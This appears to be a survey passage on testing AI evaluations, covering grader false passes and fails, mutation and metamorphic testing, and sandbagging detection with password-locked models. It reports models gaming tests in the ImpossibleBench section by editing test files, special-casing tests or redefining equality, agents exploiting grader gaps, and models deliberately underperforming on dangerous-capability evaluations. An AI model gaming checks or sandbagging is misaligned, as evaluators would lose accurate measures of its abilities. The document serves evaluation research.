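### Faults made by changing the requirements

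Small edits to code do not represent every way a solution can fail. For example, a model may write working code that does something slightly different from what the task requires. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) planted faults of this kind. LoLBench has 100 tasks. In each, an agent must add a new feature to a large existing program, working from a proposal that averages about 5,000 words.

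Peng and colleagues altered one part of a proposal, then had a language model change the reference solution to match. Most of the resulting mutants got a detail wrong, such as a default value or the limit at which the program should reject an input. Others left out a required ability or ran the wrong code, for instance by calling the old code instead of the new code. Each mutant had to pass the tests for existing features and come with a description of a situation where it would behave wrongly. Language models and experts reviewed the candidates, and 1,688 remained.

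The original 1,480 tests of the new features killed 1,031 mutants (61%). Coding agents then wrote tests to kill the surviving mutants. Each new test had to check behaviour that the proposal required and use only the program's public functions, so that it would not reject a solution just because its internal structure differed. With 622 of these tests and 132 more that ran previously untested code, the suite killed 1,620 mutants (96%).

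The increase shows that the original tests had many gaps. But the final 96% comes from the same mutants that guided the new tests, so it is comparable to the "all mutants" column in the KernelBench table, not the held-out one. Each of the 68 surviving mutants has a description of how it should fail, but no test has demonstrated the failure, so some may be impossible to kill through public functions.

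Strengthening tests in this way can change how capable AI agents appear. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks based on real bug reports, and its grader runs tests that the agent never sees. In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) altered the reference fixes and found that in 77% of tasks at least one altered version still passed the tests. Their additional tests lowered the success rates of ten leading agents by 4.2% to 9.0%. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a similar method. Their tests rejected 19.8% of the fixes that had previously passed, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

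Stricter tests may find more wrong solutions, but they may also reject correct ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because the tests depended on particular behaviour of the reference fix. Li and colleagues guarded against this by also requiring each new test to give the same result after edits that preserved the program's behaviour. That requirement is a metamorphic relation, though they do not call it one.

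### Finding correct solutions that the grader rejects

False acceptances are easier to prove than false rejections. One wrong solution that passes is enough to show that a test is weak, but a solution that fails may really be wrong, so someone has to decide whether it meets the requirements.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, give an example from SWE-bench Verified. The bug report describes a date-entry form that crashes when it receives a very large year. The hidden test passes only if the repaired code returns exactly the text "0-0-0" in this case, but that requirement isn't in the report. A fix that stops the crash but returns the date as the user entered it would fail.

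To find overly specific tests, Aggarwal and Hu gave two language models each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models answered no. On tasks with known answers, this method flagged 89% of those with overly specific tests and 4% of those without. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind.

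Aggarwal and Hu then had a language model loosen the tests on flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified and reran 2,186 fixes that had failed. With the looser tests, 61% passed. Some of these fixes may still be wrong, because a looser test can let mistakes through. When they forced the same model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed fixes passed. The difference is good evidence that many flagged tests were too strict, but 61% probably overestimates the share of fixes that were correct.

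OpenAI has used SWE-bench Verified in assessments under its Preparedness Framework, which covers severe risks from its models. When it released the benchmark, OpenAI warned in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* that tests in the original SWE-bench were often so specific that they could reject correct solutions. Its later audit, *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that the tests in at least 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks, rejected working solutions. That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because tasks that models often fail are more likely to have overly strict tests. But even if the other 362 tasks were perfect, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16% of the benchmark.

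Benchmarks outside programming also mis-score agents. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs recorded as failures by agents that use websites and desktop software. In 16 of them (10.7%) the agent had completed the task, and in another seven (4.7%) the task was broken. In one of the 16, the grader had rejected a correct list of five recommended books.

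The 10.7% is a share of recorded failures, not of correct solutions. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and the grader passes 40 solutions, all of them correct. If 10.7% of the 60 recorded failures were also correct solutions, the grader would have rejected about 6.4 of 46.4 correct solutions, so *b* in the earlier formula would be about 14%. Dong and colleagues reviewed only failures, so their study provides no estimate of *a*.

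### Testing both directions at once

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested graders with several solutions whose correctness they knew in advance. Their method combines metamorphic and mutation testing, though they do not use those terms.

| Solution | How the tester makes it | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Use the benchmark's own solution | Pass |
| Do-nothing | Leave everything unchanged | Fail |
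| Near-miss | Remove one step from the reference, or change one value slightly | Fail |
| Harmless variation | Add a step that changes nothing, such as looking up a record | Pass |

The near-misses are mutants of the reference solution. The harmless variation is the follow-up case of a metamorphic test whose relation is that the verdict should not change.

Zhang and colleagues applied this method to 146 tasks from τ²-bench, in which an agent handles requests to an airline or a bank. The graders judged every solution correctly on 89 tasks. On another 33, they rejected the do-nothing solution but accepted at least one near-miss, and they rejected only 53% of near-misses on average. No grader rejected a harmless variation, but this is weak evidence that they accept every correct solution, because the variation was only one extra record lookup, which is about the smallest possible.

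For other benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues had an AI agent read the grader's code and write solutions to exploit its gaps. One grader for a data-processing task compared only overall totals, so it gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". They also found that the language model that grades the MCP-Atlas benchmark rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer in 47 of 500 tasks.

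*DocOps* (2026), a benchmark for editing documents, reports both false passes and false fails by its own grader. A human check of 128 verdicts found three of each. The grader also caught 174 of 180 planted faults, but that test alone would not have revealed the false fails.

### Agents that do nothing

Every test of a grader should include the do-nothing solution, because it takes almost no effort to run. It should normally score zero. Zhu and colleagues include such checks in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which separates two requirements. Task validity requires that an agent can succeed only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Outcome validity requires that the grader passes an attempt only if the agent really succeeded.

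In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The right response leaves the database unchanged, so the grader passes any agent that changes nothing. These tasks make up 38% of the airline section and 6% of the retail section. An agent that returned only empty replies therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, more than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

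The grader correctly requires the database to stay unchanged, but the score doesn't show whether the agent understood the rules. A better grader would also check that the agent looked up the ticket and told the customer why it could not be changed. The successor still had this weakness in 2026, when Zhang and colleagues found that doing nothing earned full marks on 23 of their 146 tasks.

Some developers now run this check routinely. *Anchor* (2026) reports that the do-nothing agent scored zero on all 300 tasks of its business-software benchmark. This rules out tasks that are already solved at the start, but little else. Zhang and colleagues tested 72 tasks from two benchmarks of technical and scientific tasks. Doing nothing failed on all 72, yet the graders for nine of them accepted output with a real defect.

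An agent that takes simple actions without solving the task can expose further problems. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent tests a guess about a database's contents by making the database pause if the guess is right. The original grader looked for the pause command in the database's log without checking that the database had carried it out, so agents could pass by inserting the command anywhere. Zhu and colleagues found that this had inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, an error like this could lead a developer to restrict a model for an ability it does not have.

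### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Agents can also get undeserved passes by interfering with the grader. Zhu and colleagues found that agents in SWE-Lancer, another programming benchmark, could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving any tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models take such shortcuts. It borrows from mutation testing by mutating the grader's tests while leaving the task unchanged.

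Suppose a task asks for a function that squares a number, and one test checks that *f*(2) = 4. A one-off mutation changes this test to *f*(2) = 5. A conflicting mutation keeps the original test and adds the contradictory test *f*(2) = 5. Under the instructions, the model must follow the task description and stop if the tests are wrong. A correct solution now fails the tests, so a model that passes them has broken the instructions.

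Zhong and colleagues checked their mutated SWE-bench tasks by running the original fix and an empty one, both of which should fail. They discarded 8.8% of the one-off mutations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because at least one of these fixes passed. GPT-5, the most capable model in the experiment, passed 76% of the remaining one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded.

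The conflicting version gives clearer evidence of cheating because a model cannot legitimately pass two contradictory tests. Many SWE-bench tests check details that the task description leaves open, such as the "0-0-0" in the date example. If a one-off mutation changed that text, a model could pass the new test without violating the description, and the check with the original fix would not reveal the problem.

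These models are more than a year old, so their rates are weak evidence about current models, but the experiments also show that cheating depends heavily on the set-up. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting versions of short programming puzzles under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones. Hiding the tests reduced cheating on SWE-bench tasks almost to zero, but models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance but prevented only cheating that relied on editing them. An evaluator who lets an agent see the tests should therefore also run some impossible versions with the same instructions and permissions.

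### Mutating the software that runs an experiment

A score can be wrong even if the grader judges every attempt correctly, because the software around it may use the wrong data or settings. Shulepov (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*, tested whether research projects would notice such changes. The study used four mutation operators:

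- Increase a random seed by one.
- Allow a newer version of a software library where the project had specified an exact version.
- Stop balancing the classes when dividing data between training and testing.
- Increase by one the number of parts into which the project divides its data for repeated testing.

Shulepov settled on 39 cases before running any mutants. Each case paired one mutation with a check that the project already had, such as a test suite or a documented example. Only 13 of the unmodified projects ran successfully at first, and repairs to software environments raised the number to 24. One of the mutants in those 24 cases was equivalent because the computer installed the same library version as before. The projects' checks killed 2 of the other 23 mutants, or 8.7%.

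With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 2% to 27%. Many of the checks were also unlikely to catch a mutant. In the main group of 29 cases, 22 checks required only that the program finish without an error. Both kills came from checks of this kind after the library version was changed, so those two mutants must have stopped with an error. None of the checks caught a changed seed, data split or number of parts.

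Shulepov stresses that a surviving mutant does not make a project's results irreproducible. Some survivors may be desirable, since a sound conclusion should not depend on one random seed. For a capability evaluation, a tester should mutate settings that should affect the result, such as the time limit, the number of attempts or the list of tasks. A test that compares these settings with the published protocol would catch changes that a successful run does not reveal.

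The tester can also mutate the grader to see whether the solutions used to test it are varied enough. Zhang and colleagues did this by deleting one of a grader's checks and seeing whether the verdict on any of their solutions changed. On SWE-bench Verified, at least one verdict changed in all 140 tasks examined. If no verdict changes, the tester needs to add a near-miss that only the deleted check would have caught.

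## Testing whether a dangerous-capability evaluation would miss an ability

A low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation may reflect a lack of ability, poor elicitation or sandbagging. A developer who wrongly concludes that the model lacks the ability may release it with too few safeguards.

A mistake in the set-up can hide an ability completely. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using ten models. On SecEval, a test of security knowledge, GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. The benchmark allowed five tokens per answer, but the service that ran the model required a limit of at least 16, so every question produced an error message. That score came from letters in the error messages that happened to match correct answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. Berriche and colleagues recommend reporting the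 rate of invalid responses, which would have exposed this fault.

Metamorphic tests can show whether a score depends on details of the set-up that should not matter. Mutation tests can show whether evaluators would find an ability that was deliberately hidden.

### Relations for capability scores

| What the tester changes | What should hold | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Names in the code of a hacking challenge | The score stays the same | Tested, and the relation held |
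| Order of the answer options | The score stays the same | Tested on biology questions with a small model |
| Answer format, from multiple choice to free text | The score stays the same, after allowing for guessing | Tested on safety behaviour and general knowledge |
| A notice that the task is a dangerous-capability evaluation | The score stays the same | Tried on models told to underperform |
| Number of attempts | The score does not fall | Proposal |
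| Relevant hints | The score does not fall | Proposal |

*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) tested the first relation and called it metamorphic testing. In a capture-the-flag challenge, an agent has to exploit a weakness in a program to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers took 16 challenges and automatically rewrote each one in 23 ways that left the weakness unchanged. They confirmed that the reference solution still worked, then ran 13 model configurations five times on every version.

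| Version of the challenge | Share of runs that solved it |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| New names for variables, functions and classes | 97.3% |
| Irrelevant comments added | 97.0% |
| Redundant loops added | 88.5% |
| Redundant loops, conditions, functions and comments added | 64.0% |
| Code scrambled and compressed by a separate program | 28.4% |

The models evidently did not depend on recognising familiar names. The larger drops in score are harder to interpret, because a cluttered program takes more work to read even when its weakness is the same. Across the experiment, 97.9% of failures came from the agent reaching its limit of 200,000 tokens, and 1.1% from it submitting three wrong answers. The score on the harder versions therefore depended partly on the token limit. Honarvar and colleagues did not try a higher limit because of the cost.

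This experiment could not have found an ability that the original challenges missed. The researchers deliberately chose challenges that leading models could already solve, so the scores had almost no room to rise. To look for missed abilities, a tester should also rewrite challenges that the model fails and see whether it solves any of the new versions.

Small changes in a score may be acceptable. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) covers attacks on AI agents rather than dangerous abilities. It accepts that renaming a tool can change an agent's behaviour, and examines only whether the scores are stable enough to support the same conclusions. For a capability evaluation, a sensible version of this standard is that a harmless edit should not move the model across the threshold at which the developer adds safeguards.

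### Answer order and answer format

WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that a small model, Gemma 2B, answered 172 of its questions correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options. The model still chose the right answer in every order for 39 of them when the researchers removed the question and left only the options. The options contained clues such as length, since the longest option was correct in 42% of all the questions. A score can therefore stay the same when the options are reordered and still overstate what a model knows. Testers should also delete the questions and check that the score falls to the level of guessing.

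Reordering the answer options can also help detect sandbagging. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) applied it to models told to underperform and found that their answers tended towards particular positions in the list.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on answer format, although it measures safety behaviour rather than dangerous ability. The main experiment scored 60,112 answers from six models on bias, truthfulness, flattery and unnecessary refusals. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times to produce one answer. A separate experiment gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and free-text form.

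| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Free text | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to flattery | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The two formats also used different graders. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the free text, so the differences combine the effects of format and grading.

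For general knowledge, we should expect some fall when the options are removed, because a model can no longer guess among four answers. If it knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its multiple-choice score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 85.4% then implies *k* ≈ 80.5%, so guessing would explain about five of the nine points. Some of the remainder may come from questions that make no sense without their options. Gringras found three of these among the 50 general-knowledge questions. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes using a language model to identify the WMDP-Bio questions that could be asked without options.

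The scaffolds matter because evaluators often use similar programs for elicitation. Two of them lowered the overall safety score by 0.8 points each. The third, which splits a question into parts and combines the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. It usually left the answer options out of the parts. When Gringras put the options back for a sample of 200 questions, four of five models regained 40% to 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth regained nothing. Software meant to help a model can therefore lower its score by removing information. Gringras did not test evaluations of chemical or biological knowledge and leaves open whether they are equally sensitive.

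### Attempts, hints and notices

If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the evaluator counts a task as solved after any success, extra attempts can never lower the score, so a fall would reveal a fault in the software. A score that is still rising at the last attempt is more informative, because it shows that the evaluation has not reached the model's limit. Even if all ten attempts fail, the model's success rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

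Cybench would suit a test of hints because its instructions come in an easy version and a hard one, with different amounts of information. Honarvar and colleagues used Cybench as one of their two collections, but their main experiment included only the easy version. In the closest published comparison, Berriche and colleagues asked for the same analysis of cyberattacks with no examples, with worked examples, or with an instruction to reason step by step. Scores differed by up to 40 points. The grader read only the last line of each response, so a model could name the right techniques in its reasoning and receive no credit. A hint that changes the form of an answer can therefore lower the score even if it helps the model.

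*Propensities Please* (2026) uses a metamorphic relation to detect sandbagging, though it doesn't call it a metamorphic relation. A model receives data-analysis questions either alone or with a notice that they belong to a dangerous-capability evaluation and that it will lose some of its abilities if it scores high. A model that always does its best should score the same in both conditions. The models in this experiment had instructions to underperform on such evaluations, so the researchers knew the comparison should reveal underperformance. A model that recognised the evaluation without the notice could underperform in both conditions and still satisfy the relation.

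### Models with a known hidden ability

Researchers train a password-locked model to underperform unless its input contains a particular password. They do not usually call it a mutant, but it can serve as one, with the unlocked model as the original. Evaluators without the password kill the mutant if they bring out the hidden ability or correctly report that the model is sandbagging.

Someone who does have the password can then measure how much of the ability the evaluators found:

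recovered share = (score after elicitation − locked score) ÷ (unlocked score − locked score).

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Evaluation | Locked | After elicitation | Unlocked | Gain in points | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 20% | 50% | 60% | 30 | 30/40 = 0.75 |
| Biology | 50% | 68% | 70% | 18 | 18/20 = 0.90 |

Elicitation raised the hacking score more, but it left a quarter of the hidden performance undiscovered, compared with a tenth in biology.

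The recovered share can be greater than 1, because the password may not bring out a model's best performance. In one case from Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game, the password raised a model's hacking score by 13 points and training raised it by 36, a recovered share of about 2.8. The training must have taught the model something or brought out ability that the password did not. Anyone who attributed the whole 36-point gain to sandbagging would have greatly overestimated how much the model was sandbagging.

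### The sandbagging game

The game was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team of three or four people prepared the models, and another of the same size had to identify the sandbaggers. The practice round and the final each had five models, two of which were sandbaggers. Every sandbagger had to score at least ten points higher with its password than without it on at least one evaluation. The benign models had to score within five points of the models they came from, so that lost ability could not be mistaken for sandbagging.

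In the practice round, the evaluators caught one of the two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms. In the final round, they spent 160 person-hours without being allowed to train the models and classified one of five correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train them, they classified two correctly.

| Approach | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading records of the model's answers | Caught a sandbagger in practice, but gave many false alarms in the final |
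| Changing the prompt | Often raised benign models' scores as much as sandbaggers' |
| Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise dishonesty from activations | Pointed to one sandbagger on many tasks, but also responded to harmless behaviour |
| Training on one correct solution to a task from the same evaluation | Brought out the full hidden performance of both sandbaggers in the final, but also improved some benign models |
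| Training on a solution from a different evaluation | Helped with the model that sandbagged widely, but not with the one that sandbagged only on hacking |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | Did not improve the sandbaggers' scores |
| Adding noise to the weights (tried after the game) | Gave small and unreliable gains |

Training on a single solution was the most successful approach, although the evaluators ran out of time to try it on the hacking tasks. Its success with the second sandbagger came after the game, when everyone knew which models were sandbagging. The evaluators also trained for many rounds and kept the version with the highest score. Choosing the best of several noisy scores can make even an unchanged model appear to improve, which may have added to the false alarms.

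Those false alarms matter less if the aim is to measure ability. One benign model gained ten points on difficult science questions, and the evaluators wrongly concluded that it was sandbagging. But the higher score was better evidence of what the model could do. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training in their evaluations rather than rely on detecting sandbagging.

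Ten models and one team of evaluators are far too few to estimate a detection rate. Two correct answers out of five are consistent with a long-run rate from about 5% to 85%. Both sandbaggers in the final came from the same original model. All the tasks also had clear answers, while in open-ended research there may be no correct solution to train on.

Planted underperformance may also be easier to undo than the real kind, since a model with its own reasons to underperform might resist training. But such a model might be easier to catch if it had to reason in writing about when to underperform.

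### Different locks need different methods

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) later found that training can work badly even on password-locked models. They tested four locked versions of the language model Mistral. Two had only a password lock. The other two were circuit-broken, which means further training had disrupted their internal representations. The table shows accuracy after three ordinary elicitation methods.

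| Model | Five examples in the prompt | Prefilling | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.8% | 57.0% | 28.2% |
| Password-locked, instruction-tuned | 51.4% | 50.3% | 17.8% |
| Circuit-broken, base | 26.8% | 60.8% | 58.4% |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned | 28.1% | 25.4% | 29.4% |

Prompting worked much better than training on the password-locked models, the opposite of what Taylor and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Niyigaba and colleagues took their training examples from MMLU, while Taylor and colleagues used a solution from the evaluation itself. Evaluators who had tried only one of these methods would have badly underestimated at least one of the four models. Trying several methods and using the highest score is safer.

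Niyigaba and colleagues also tested models they had simply told to underperform. With that instruction, Llama 3.3 70B scored 14.5% on WMDP, where random guessing would give about 25%. Unless many of its answers were unreadable, a score that far below chance suggests that the model recognised the right answers and avoided them. Training on correct examples raised the score to about 58%.

Some methods recover nearly all of a hidden ability but need information that a real evaluator would not have. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) changed the activations in one layer of a locked model to resemble those it has when answering honestly. This worked in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovered share of 0.96, but failed on circuit-broken models. To get those honest activations, the researchers first had to make the same model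 answer honestly, which requires the password if the model is password-locked.

### Validation of cyber and biology evaluations

Nobody appears to have published a mutation score for a dangerous-capability evaluation in cybersecurity or biology. Taylor and colleagues included a hacking evaluation in their final round, but with only two sandbaggers. Niyigaba and colleagues report accuracy on WMDP, not the share of locked models that an evaluation would catch. Relation tests are almost as rare. Honarvar and colleagues provide the clearest example for cybersecurity, and the nearest equivalent for biology is the 2024 check of answer order on one small model.

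Developers mostly publish information about their graders and the limits of their tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes comparing an automatic grader for questions about biological threats with a biosecurity expert's judgement, then revising the grader and its scoring rules after the expert's feedback. This is useful evidence about the grader, but it cannot show whether the elicitation was good enough. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI also converted ProtocolQA, a biology test that asks models to find errors in laboratory procedures, to short written answers. Giving the same models both versions would test the format relation on a biology evaluation.

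Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) acknowledges that its chemical and biological evaluations cover only knowledge and experimental design, not every ability that could help in practice. A locked model cannot reveal this gap, because it underperforms only on tasks that the evaluation includes. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that results on written or simulated tasks may not predict success in a laboratory.

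Trials with people come closer to measuring the danger itself. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines tests of biological knowledge and agent tasks with a trial of how much the model Beam helps people. It also warns that higher accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions does not by itself demonstrate a practical ability to make chemical weapons. For those questions, Beam's developers compared the probabilities the model gave the four answer letters instead of having it write an answer. On one of the cybersecurity benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited, switching from written answers to letter probabilities raised one model's score from 45.7% to 86.6% and lowered another's from 85.9% to 59.2%. A developer who gets a low score with one method should repeat the test with the other. If several models have been through trials with people, the developer can also check whether the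 models that help people most get the highest scores.
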